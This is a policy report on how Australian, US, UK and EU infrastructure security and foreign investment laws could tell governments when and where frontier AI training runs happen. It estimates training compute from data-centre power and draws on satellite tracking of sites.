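# Using infrastructure security laws to gain visibility into frontier AI training runs

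## What would a government need to know about a training run, and who knows it?

Infrastructure security laws let a government find out who owns, controls and operates the facilities a country depends on, such as power stations, ports and telephone networks. Some also let it block a sale or order an owner to make changes. Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all have such laws, and some of them now cover data centres. Companies train the most advanced AI models in the largest data centres, so a government might learn about a large training run from whoever owns or runs the site, even where no law requires the AI developer to report it.

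A government may need to know about training runs to enforce its laws. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the source of much of the argument for overseeing AI through its hardware, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that if a law requires safety measures during training, courts can punish a breach only if somebody knows it happened. Barnett (2026) considers a more drastic case in *The Closing Window*, arguing that a government that may one day want to slow or halt AI development must be able to monitor training within its borders.

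### What a training run is

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's output fits patterns in an enormous body of data. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and call the total used to train a model its training compute. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training runs (among the largest of their time) at around 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish in a reasonable time, companies spread the work over hundreds of thousands of specialised chips called GPUs.

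Running a finished model, known as inference, takes far less computation than training it. By Ostrovsky's figures, one chatbot response takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations, so a frontier training run uses about as many operations as a trillion responses. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can then run on only a few. Proposals for oversight concentrate on training mainly for this reason, since copies of a finished model can run almost anywhere.

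The final training run comes at the end of a longer process, and companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run, according to Ostrovsky. Busy chips in a data centre may be doing any of this work, or answering users' questions.

Frontier training runs need special buildings because the chips exchange data constantly and engineers pack them close together. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the AI hardware tracking group Epoch AI, describes a standard cabinet of 72 GPUs that draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot efficiently remove the heat this produces, so the operator needs liquid cooling and rows of large chillers outside, which satellites can photograph. Construction typically takes around two years, though xAI reportedly built its first Colossus site in 122 days.

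### Five facts and three moments

Visibility here means that a government knows five facts about a run: that it exists, where it is, who is behind it, how large it is, and when it happens. Sastry and colleagues use the word more broadly, to mean understanding how anyone develops or uses AI. In practice, a government can know some of these five facts without knowing the others. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. An official who knew the site's address, owner and power supply would still not know whether a run was under way there on a given day.

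Early knowledge is visibility that a government gains before a run ends, and the government's options depend on how early it comes. Before construction, officials may still be able to refuse an investment or attach conditions to it. Once the building stands but the run has not started, they can question the developer about security and safety tests. During the run they can still ask for a halt, but by then the company has spent much of the money. A run can last months. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training time of frontier language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs longer than roughly nine months made little economic sense.

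These moments can be dated at the first site of OpenAI's Stargate programme, in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a timeline drawn from satellite images and public filings, dates the start of land clearing to the end of May 2024 and full operation of the first of eight buildings to around 26 September 2025. It estimates that the last two came into operation in November 2026. Crusoe, the company that built the campus, officially announced its plans only in July 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe signs $3.4bn joint venture with Blue Owl*, so a government that relied on the news would have missed the start of land clearing.

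The Abilene dates also show that the moments can overlap. The first building alone held the equivalent of about 127,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, a chip commonly used for comparison. xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, on about 100,000. A developer could therefore have started a frontier run in that building while the rest of the campus was still under construction. A report due on "completion" would then have come more than a year late.

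### Who holds which fact

The work at Abilene is split among many companies. Robb (2025) reported in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* that Lancium's role is limited to finding the land and providing the power infrastructure. Much of the money came through a $15 billion joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, which Crusoe (2025) announced in stages. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Microsoft was reportedly once a middleman between the two.

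Stripped of names, the chain has four kinds of party, and each holds a different share of the five facts.

| Party | Does a run exist? | Place | People behind it | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner or investor | Usually unknown | Known | Owners, often the main tenant | Planned power capacity | Construction schedule |
| Data centre operator | Usually unknown | Known | Direct tenant | Power supplied to the computers | Date each hall opens |
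| Cloud provider | Can often suspect it | Known | Paying customer | Chips and hours billed | Dates of reservation and use |
| AI developer | Known | Known | Known | Planned and actual training compute | Start and expected end |

The operator and the cloud provider differ in who owns the computers. In colocation, the operator rents out space, power and cooling, and the customer brings its own machines. The operator then sees the tenant's name and electricity use. A cloud provider owns the chips and bills for their use, so it knows how much computing each customer buys. How much it can tell about the work itself is a harder technical question.

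The parties who can inform the government early therefore know little about the run, and the one party that knows everything comes last in the chain. Early information can also go out of date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and that Microsoft then took up an adjacent 900-megawatt site with Crusoe. An investor who had told the government in good faith who the expected user was would have named the wrong company.

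Sometimes the chain is short. Google and Meta build data centres, own the chips and train models in them. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a government would have a short list of companies to question. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that most of the capacity is used by others, so ownership does not show which of these companies' sites host frontier runs.

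### Three legal tools

Under foreign investment review, a government screens foreign purchases or investments and can block them or attach conditions. A transaction triggers the review, and the investor must notify the government and describe itself, its owners and what it proposes to buy or build. This can happen very early. Astris Law, an Australian firm, tells clients raising foreign capital for a data centre to deal with review at the term-sheet stage, when the parties have agreed only the outline of a deal. A&O Shearman's *Data centre projects in Australia* advises that approvals can now determine a project's sequence, its design and even which customers it may serve. But a domestic company building with domestic money generally doesn't trigger review, and countries differ on whether review covers greenfield investment, which means building a new facility rather than buying an existing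 one.

An asset register is a government list of critical infrastructure assets that records who owns, controls and operates them. If a facility fits the legal definition, its owners and operators must supply these facts and correct them when they change, even if nobody is selling the facility. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (the SOCI Act) works this way. *Simpler framework, stronger ministerial power* (Lane, Jones and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge of who owns and controls critical infrastructure as one of the things the Act gives the government. A register entry lasts for years, so it suits facts that change slowly, such as location and ownership, but is a poor guide to when a training run takes place.

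Operator reporting duties require whoever runs a facility or service to give the government specified information. These duties differ most in what triggers them. Many apply only after an incident, such as a cyberattack, so the government learns nothing from them while a site is running normally. Others depend on a site's capacity. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. It also required AI companies to notify the government before a frontier training run and to report large foreign cloud jobs. President Trump has since revoked the order, but it remains the clearest example of a duty to report location and size directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes much the same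 notices, and suggests that auditors of the largest data centres could in time receive detailed, anonymised reports of how customers use them. Know-your-customer rules, which require a provider to verify who its customers are, could help identify the people behind a run.

Only a duty to report training is triggered by the decision to train a model. Other duties are triggered by deals, buildings, incidents or customers, which serve as proxies for that decision. How well they work depends on how closely frontier training remains tied to large sites.

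### Is computing power the right thing to watch?

Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse someone a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can copy it again. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated in a few companies. At the time of their report, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data centre GPUs, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands made the lithography machines TSMC relied on. Most of these properties are weaker in data, algorithms and skilled people.

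Sastry and colleagues thought that knowing a cluster's location and owner was not enough, because cloud companies rent most of their machines to customers. They also wanted providers to check customers' identities and report large uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats providers as intermediaries between regulators and developers, and examines whether they could verify customers, classify workloads and account for compute.

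The physical half of the argument still holds. Barnett writes that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres and that chip production remains extremely concentrated. Outsiders with no legal authority can find much of this computing power. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to its page *AI data centers*. Compulsory reporting might add roughly the other 56%.

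Critics mainly question whether training compute still indicates what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. The extra training likely took less than 10% of the original compute, yet with longer thinking time the score on a hard science test rose from 48% to 77%. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) adds that some gains come from outside the model, such as from better tools and more computing time per answer. It recommends keeping rules aimed at models and adding other kinds of oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites researcher Sara Hooker's harsher view that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

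However, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared test scores across models and found that extra thinking time brings diminishing gains, and that models with more training compute score higher at any given amount of thinking time. To reach 70% on the same science test, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP had to produce 1.6 million tokens (fragments of text), while those trained with 10²⁵ needed about 111,000. Thinking longer can make up for a smaller training run, but only up to a point, and in this case it took about fourteen times as many tokens.

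Much of this dispute is less important for visibility, because the critics mostly object to compute as a measure of danger. A government that only wants to know that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is coming needs the run to be hard to hide, and it still is. Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem because it allows equally capable models to be trained at smaller sites. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take a tenth of that in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. The largest runs would stay visible, but runs that produce models as capable as today's largest would gradually stop being visible.

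### Using laws written for another purpose

Existing infrastructure law is attractive because a government already has it. The SOCI Act comes with a regulator, penalties and restrictions on disclosing what companies hand over. Those restrictions matter because, as Sastry and colleagues warn, a collection of facts about frontier training would be a prime target for spies. Australia's Department of Home Affairs says the Act has improved visibility of critical assets. The Act also gives the minister emergency powers to gather information from companies, direct them to act and authorise the country's signals intelligence agency to step in. However, the government intends those powers for serious incidents, so they are a poor fit for routine questions about who is training what. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (2025) also calls them untested.

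The opposing worry is that the Act was written for a different purpose. White & Case's *Review of the SOCI Act* summarizes its primary objective as protecting critical assets from threats that could disrupt essential services or endanger national security. The Act is therefore mainly about assets that fail or that an enemy gets into, whereas a training run may alarm a government even when it goes as planned and the facility is working normally. Legislators who worry about blackouts and sabotage define assets by who relies on them and collect facts about owners and hazards. They have no particular reason to ask about training compute.

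Good Ancestors' *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, a 2025 submission from an Australian charity, argues that AI is becoming an essential service, so protecting the sites where companies train and run widely used models falls within the Act's purpose. This is convincing for a data centre running a model that hospitals and banks depend on, but weaker for one training a model nobody uses yet. In the second case, the argument has to rely on the national security part of the Act's objective, which supports it fairly well when the concern is theft of a model or hostile foreign control of the site, but less well when the government has a general wish to know what domestic companies are building.

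Stretching the law also has practical drawbacks. Allens' *Three papers, one message* (2026) reports concern that layers of legal requirements, each defensible alone, together make foreign investment in Australia particularly hard. Companies that suspect officials of using a resilience law to watch their research may also volunteer less about the outages and intrusions the law was meant to reveal. Parliament could avoid some of this by adding knowledge of large-scale AI training to the Act as a separate purpose. It may have an opportunity to do so, because the government sought comments until 31 July 2026 on 21 measures to overhaul the Act. *SoCI Act 2.0* (Bloch, Rountree and colleagues, 2026) calls the overhaul potentially the Act's biggest shake-up since it began.

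## How much do a data centre's size and power supply reveal?

For AI, the most useful fact about a building that infrastructure laws can give a government is its rated IT load, the electrical power in megawatts (MW) that a data centre can supply to its computing equipment. An official who knows this figure can estimate how large a training run the site could complete in a given time, but cannot tell from it whether anyone is carrying out such a run there.

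### From megawatts to training compute

The first step is to divide the site's power by the power one chip needs, which gives the number of chips. The official then multiplies by each chip's top speed, and by utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. (They lose a lot of time waiting for data.) Multiplying by the length of the run gives its total compute:

training compute = (site power ÷ power per chip) × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

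*NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a data sheet from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100's speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second, or about 10¹⁵, and its power use as 1.37 kilowatts, including the host processor, networking and a share of the cooling. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 30 MW site can power about 21,400 H100s, with a combined top speed of 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If utilisation is 40%, they perform 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 7.4 × 10²³ a day. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 135 days, and one of 10²⁵, roughly the scale of GPT-4, takes about two weeks.

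Doubling a site's power halves the training time. At 1 MW, a threshold proposed in Australia, the larger run would take 11 years. At 30 MW, another proposed threshold, it would take 135 days, as calculated above. A site of 1.4 gigawatts (GW), slightly bigger than any now operating, would hold a million H100s and finish the run in three days.

The H100 is now an old chip. NVIDIA puts 40,000 of its current Rubin chips in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. A Rubin performs 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit numbers are less precise, but Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates data centre size, says that most frontier training runs use them, to the best of the group's knowledge. The table keeps utilisation at 40% and assumes that the whole site works on one run.

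| Site | Training compute | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | 405 days | 181 days | 41 days |
| 1 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 years | 5 years | 14 months |
| 30 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 days | 6 days | 33 hours |
| 30 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | 135 days | 60 days | 14 days |
| 1.4 GW | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 hours | 3 hours | 43 minutes |
| 1.4 GW | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 days | 31 hours | 7 hours |

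The GB300, from the generation before the Rubin, falls in between. Based on the figures in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, 30 MW of GB300s would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 82 days at 16-bit precision or 41 days at 8-bit.

Newer chips matter most for small sites. One megawatt now powers fewer than six cabinets of 72 Rubins, which could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in six weeks. A 10²⁶ run would take them 14 months, or about seven at NVIDIA's listed 4-bit training speed, though the 40% utilisation assumed is probably too high for 4-bit training. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, so a 1 MW site is still an unlikely place for a 10²⁶ run, but such a run is now possible in theory.

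The 40% utilisation figure is an assumption, and some developers do much worse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) on a recent NVIDIA chip, or 18% counting restarts. At 18%, the 30 MW site full of H100s would take 300 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 135. A 30 MW site could therefore take anywhere from two weeks to ten months, depending on its chips and how well the engineers use them.

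A document's power figure may cover the whole facility or only its IT equipment. A grid connection supplies the whole facility, including the cooling. By default, Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times the IT load at sites run by the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere, so a 1.4 GW connection may support only 1 GW of IT load. Official rules of thumb can also mislead. The UK's technology ministry equates 1 GW of IT load with about a million high-end GPUs (DSIT, 2025), but the figures above imply about 714,000 H100s or 400,000 Rubins for the same load.

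### The largest known runs and sites

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But that model is well over a year old, and developers have very likely done larger runs since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace has continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

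Outsiders can't easily check this, because they often have to guess at training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but it labels the figure speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, which leaves unclear whether the run passed 10²⁶. Runs above 10²⁶ FLOP are also becoming common. The first in Epoch AI's records produced Grok 3, released in February 2025, and the group extrapolates to around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

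Data centres are easier to measure than training runs. Epoch AI estimates that in late November 2026 the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1,246 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100s. Running at 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, the whole site could repeat Grok 4's training in about five days. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, was second at 1,037 MW, and Stargate Abilene was third at 824 MW. The order changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still listed New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

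Even at this scale, power is only a rough indicator of computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle site has 63% more IT power than Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta but only about 6% more computing capacity. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, which evidently provide less computing capacity per megawatt than the GPUs Microsoft mostly buys.

Epoch AI calculates that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. These rates imply that the largest sites get about 40% more computing from each megawatt every year. If a legislature fixes a threshold in megawatts, the sites it covers will therefore grow more capable, and so will the sites just below it.

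Individual runs are also using more power. According to Epoch AI's summary of *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper it wrote with the American electricity research institute EPRI, the largest runs drew more than 100 MW by 2025, and their power had historically grown 2.2 times a year. *Scaling Intelligence* forecasts that the largest runs will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028, as S&P Global reported, and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. If the forecast is roughly right, a rule that starts at 30 MW should easily cover the sites that host them.

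### What the calculation leaves open

The calculation gives an upper limit because it assumes that AI chips fill the building and that they all work continuously on one model. Rated IT load is not evidence for any of these assumptions.

Most data centres don't exist for AI. DSIT counts around 330 in the UK with a combined IT load of about 1.8 GW, or an average of 5.5 MW. A site of that size full of H100s could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about 74 days. But AI made up a third of UK computing demand in 2024, and the rest was ordinary work such as databases and web services. An official who knew only each site's size and power supply could not tell which few were worth asking about.

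Even AI chips may be running inference instead of training. In research for DSIT, the consultancy McKinsey estimates that inference made up 16% of UK computing demand in 2023 and will reach between 57% and 71% by 2035. If so, a large site will become weaker evidence of training over time.

Knowing who owns a data centre isn't enough to identify who is behind a run either. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. It lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. The June 2026 list gives no user for CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, although the site was due to reach the equivalent of 250,000 H100s that month. By the same arithmetic as before, that is enough for a 10²⁶ run in about six days.

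A company's computing capacity can grow without its training runs getting larger. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Much of the extra capacity probably went into experiments. An official watching only the buildings would have expected GPT-5's run to be larger. A company can also spread one run over several sites, in which case an estimate based on any single site would be too low.

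Timing is the hardest of the five facts to infer from a building. A run can't start in a hall before the hall opens, but it may start a year later or never. Annual electricity figures don't help much, since AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average whatever they are doing.

### What anyone can already see

Very large sites leave a paper trail long before they open. A developer has to ask a utility or grid operator for power and local authorities for permits, and the company or its suppliers often announce the project.

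The earliest of these records are also the least reliable, because companies request power for projects they may later revise or abandon. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that only half of those will reach their planned capacity. It concludes that a quarter of the planned power will come into use. This forecast seems a little low, because a site that falls short of its plan still uses some power. Even so, a government that added up grid applications would probably overestimate future computing several times over.

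Air quality permits reveal more. Data centres normally need one because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. Epoch AI can usually learn the number and capacity of the generators from the application, and sometimes the owner's name, the blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though this is becoming less true of the largest AI sites.

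For sites under construction, Epoch AI relies heavily on satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, they can use this figure to estimate the IT load. They can then estimate the number of chips from the IT load and what they know about which chips the owner has bought.

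Estimates of a data centre's power capacity can be surprisingly accurate. Epoch AI estimated the cooling capacity of a Google building in Omaha at 210.5 MW from its seven cooling towers, each with two fans, and this almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. At Abilene, the group had six separate sources for the power of each building, with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. It believes 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That error is smaller than the uncertainty about utilisation or chip type in the table above.

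Estimates based on visible cooling equipment can be wrong. An early estimate put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. The analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside.

By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's estimated coverage had risen slightly to 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because nobody knows the world total exactly. The missing capacity differs systematically from the covered capacity because Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and includes those that will have roughly 100 MW of IT power or more when complete, with a lower threshold abroad.

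Satellites can also observe data centres in places where a government has no legal powers. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a similar model that SemiAnalysis sells to companies for forecasting and tracking construction. A government could buy the same images and have its own analysts study them.

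### What a legal duty would add

Requiring a gigawatt site in Texas to report its location, owner and power supply would mostly confirm what the public already knows, since outsiders can follow such a site from the time the land is cleared.

The law could add more to what is known about smaller sites. A 30 MW data centre is well below the size that outside trackers look for in the United States, yet with current chips it could complete a 10²⁶ run in two weeks to two months at the utilisation assumed above. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites under 100 MW are harder to find and could together hold a significant amount of computing. It also has trouble where local authorities don't publish permits online. A register with a low threshold would fill both gaps, but it would also include a great many buildings that have nothing to do with AI.

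A legal duty could also give the government information earlier. Epoch AI adds a planned site only once construction has begun, while the law could require an investor or developer to describe the project before then. Because many planned projects are never built, the government would need updates as well as a first notice.

A government would learn the most by asking what is inside the building. Epoch AI says that even with a perfect analysis of a site, it sometimes cannot tell who uses the computers, or in what proportion, because the companies keep these deals secret. It also considers chip counts a better basis for its estimates than cooling equipment, but can rarely get them. A government with the power to demand information could ask for the tenant's name and the number and type of chips, provided it asked a company that knows the answers.

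## What does foreign investment review reveal, and when?

Foreign investment review can inform officials about a data centre project before construction starts, but how much they learn depends on which deals they review and what they ask the investor. The rules in Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union differ on both points, most of all in how they treat greenfield projects.

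### Australia

Under the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, foreign investors must notify Australia's Treasurer of certain proposed investments. The Treasurer, advised by the Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB), can allow an investment, attach conditions to it or prohibit it. According to the Australian Government's *Australia's Foreign Investment Policy* (2026), the law presumes that investments should go ahead unless they are contrary to the national interest or national security, and the overwhelming majority do. The government's *Quarterly report on foreign investment* records 311 approved commercial proposals, worth A$79.7 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

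Many deals must be reported only if their value exceeds a threshold. The threshold is zero for foreign government investors, which can include public pension funds, and higher than usual for some private investors from countries that have free trade agreements with Australia. A private American company therefore does not have to report some purchases that a sovereign wealth fund would.

Under a stricter rule, a foreign investor needs approval before starting a "national security business" of any value or acquiring a direct interest in one. A direct interest is generally a stake of at least 10%, or a smaller stake that brings influence or control. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Regulation 2015* (2025) defines these businesses, taking much of the definition from the SOCI Act. They include the responsible entity for an asset under that Act and any direct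 interest holder in a critical infrastructure asset. They also include, for example, businesses that hold security-classified information or supply critical technology for military use.

Because the regulation relies on the SOCI Act's terms, widening those terms automatically widens mandatory notification. This has happened twice. Changes to the Act in December 2021 brought more businesses into the category and, as the Australian Government's *Guidance Note 8* (2023) explains, made it compulsory to report some foreign investments that had been voluntary to report. The government exempted agreements made before 14 December 2021, but it made no such exemption when further changes took effect in April 2022.

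If Parliament made large AI training sites a class of critical infrastructure asset, a foreign company would need approval before starting a business that runs one or buying 10% of such a business. This is probably the easiest way for Australia to get early notice of foreign-owned training sites, since a single definition would serve both the asset register and investment review.

Parliament would need to word the definition carefully, because the duty to notify applies only if it is publicly known, or if reasonable inquiries would show, that a business fits the category. If the definition covered "data centres used for frontier training", a buyer might make reasonable inquiries and still not discover what a secretive tenant was doing in the building. The buyer would then have no duty to notify. A definition based on the site's power capacity would avoid this problem, because any serious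 buyer checks that capacity.

The expansion of existing businesses is a larger gap. Guidance Note 8 gives the example of a foreign-owned gas storage company that raises its maximum daily withdrawals from 50 to 100 terajoules, crossing the 75-terajoule threshold for a national security business. The company doesn't have to notify anyone because it is still in the same line of work, although a foreigner who later buys a direct interest in it would have to. By the same reasoning, a foreign-owned data centre company could add a 200 MW training hall to its campus without "starting" a business. Officials could argue otherwise if the hall needed new licences or staff with different skills, or provided a materially different service, because the guidance treats these as signs of a new business. Buying extra land might require a separate filing.

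### Which Australian data centres count now

At present, a data centre's status depends mainly on whose data it holds. Under Guidance Note 8, a foreign investor must seek approval for a data centre or cloud provider that stores or has access to security-classified information. The same applies if it stores or processes "business critical data" for a government or for an entity responsible for a critical infrastructure asset. According to Allens' *Expansion in scope of transactions subject to FIRB approval rules* (2021), that phrase means personal information about at least 20,000 people, or information about a critical infrastructure asset's research, systems, operation or risk management.

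An ordinary colocation site can easily meet this test if its tenants include a government department or an electricity company, but a campus used only to train one company's models may not, however large it is. The guidance encourages, but does not require, foreigners to give notice when they plan to establish a data centre on land outside the compulsory rules.

Investors have a good reason to notify Treasury voluntarily. If they don't, the Treasurer can call in the investment on national security grounds for up to ten years afterwards, and in exceptional circumstances can force a sale. A voluntary notice removes the risk of call-in. Investors also find it hard to be sure which rules apply to them. Before the 2021 changes, Low complained in *Booming foreign investment in data centres faces regulatory heat* that there was very little public guidance. A company about to spend billions on a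 building is unlikely to skip the notice to save a filing fee, so Treasury probably hears about most of the largest foreign-owned projects, even when notice isn't compulsory.

Treasury asks about the investor ("who"), the target ("what") and the structure of the transaction ("how"). It wants to know who will ultimately control the asset, and it considers how the investor plans to develop the investment. An official could reasonably ask about the expected tenant or the planned number of chips under these headings. But the published policy doesn't tell applicants to supply either, and an investor still looking for tenants may not know the answers.

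Once the investor has paid the fee, the Treasurer has 30 days to decide. The Treasurer can add 90 days by writing to the investor and another 90 by publishing an interim order, for a total of 210, and the investor can agree to more. A 210-day review would take longer than xAI reportedly took to build its first Colossus site, but this matters less because the transaction should not proceed until the investor has an answer.

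From January 2027, Treasury will aim to decide every low-risk application within 30 days. Investments in sensitive sectors, which include critical infrastructure and critical technology, don't qualify as low-risk. Treasury lists commercial real estate as an example of a non-sensitive sector. An investor buying land for a future training site could plausibly describe the purchase either way, so how closely officials look at it may depend on how much the application says about the building's intended use.

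Larger changes may follow from Australia's 2026–27 Budget, whose reforms Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) calls the most significant update to the framework since January 2021. They include new exemptions from mandatory notification and expanded requirements for sensitive sectors, so Treasury could learn either more or less about data centres. Dechert expects draft legislation in late 2026 or later.

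Treasury runs foreign investment review, which gives it information one deal at a time. In May 2025, during an email exchange about a tax conference, a Treasury officer asked another team whether it had a summary of all the data centres built or planned in Australia, perhaps with their size and ownership. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released the email under freedom of information law. The officer evidently had to look elsewhere for such a list, but one email doesn't prove that the review staff had none, and secrecy rules might have stopped them from sharing one.

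### Australia's expectations of data centres

On 23 March 2026, the government published five non-binding standards in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026). They address the national interest, energy, water, jobs, and research and local capability. The standards apply to new and expanded developments, so they cover a new hall on an old campus, which the rule on starting a national security business does not. Small edge sites and data centres that companies run on their own premises are exempt.

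Federal regulators enforce the expectations by giving priority to the proposals that match them most closely, so projects that use a lot of power and don't match them are likely to wait. In the document, the government asks operators to report continually on their water use and to share electricity consumption data where appropriate, but it doesn't ask them to name their tenants, give the number of chips or say whether anyone intends to train a model.

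In July 2026, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin relayed an Australian Financial Review report that Treasury was considering building the expectations into foreign investment review. The government had already done so in outline in its May 2026 investment policy, which lists the expectations among the policies an investment should be consistent with and promises priority "where possible" to data centre proposals that align with them. A developer that wants a quick decision therefore has a reason to tell Treasury more about its project than the law requires. To learn about planned training, the government could add a sixth expectation without going to Parliament, but it would have no legal means of checking the answers of a company outside the review system.

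The government now intends to make national standards mandatory. According to the Victorian Government's *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (2026), federal and state leaders agreed in August 2026 that large data centres need them. In September, the prime minister's department (PM&C) published a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), which proposes requirements for large data centres and separate conditions for AI training. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that the framework would cover commercial data centres of 30 MW or more and organisations that do large-scale training in Australia, and that these organisations would have to report certain AI incidents. Both groups would be covered whether or not they are foreign-owned.

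### The United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. No fixed ownership percentage defines control. CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. Most filings are voluntary. The main exceptions are certain investments in companies with export-controlled technology and certain purchases by investors in which a foreign government has a substantial interest.

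CFIUS's regulations have no general category for data centres. They list data centres at the landing points of undersea cables as critical infrastructure, and others can qualify through the personal data they hold. A training campus in the middle of Texas may fit neither description. CFIUS could still review a foreign takeover of the company that owns it, but the buyer would often not have to file.

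Greenfield projects mostly fall outside CFIUS's powers. In an example from its regulations, a foreign company arranges finance, builds a plant, hires staff and buys the technology it needs. CFIUS cannot review this because the company has not acquired an American business. This seriously limits what a government can learn about AI through CFIUS, because nearly all the largest training sites are new.

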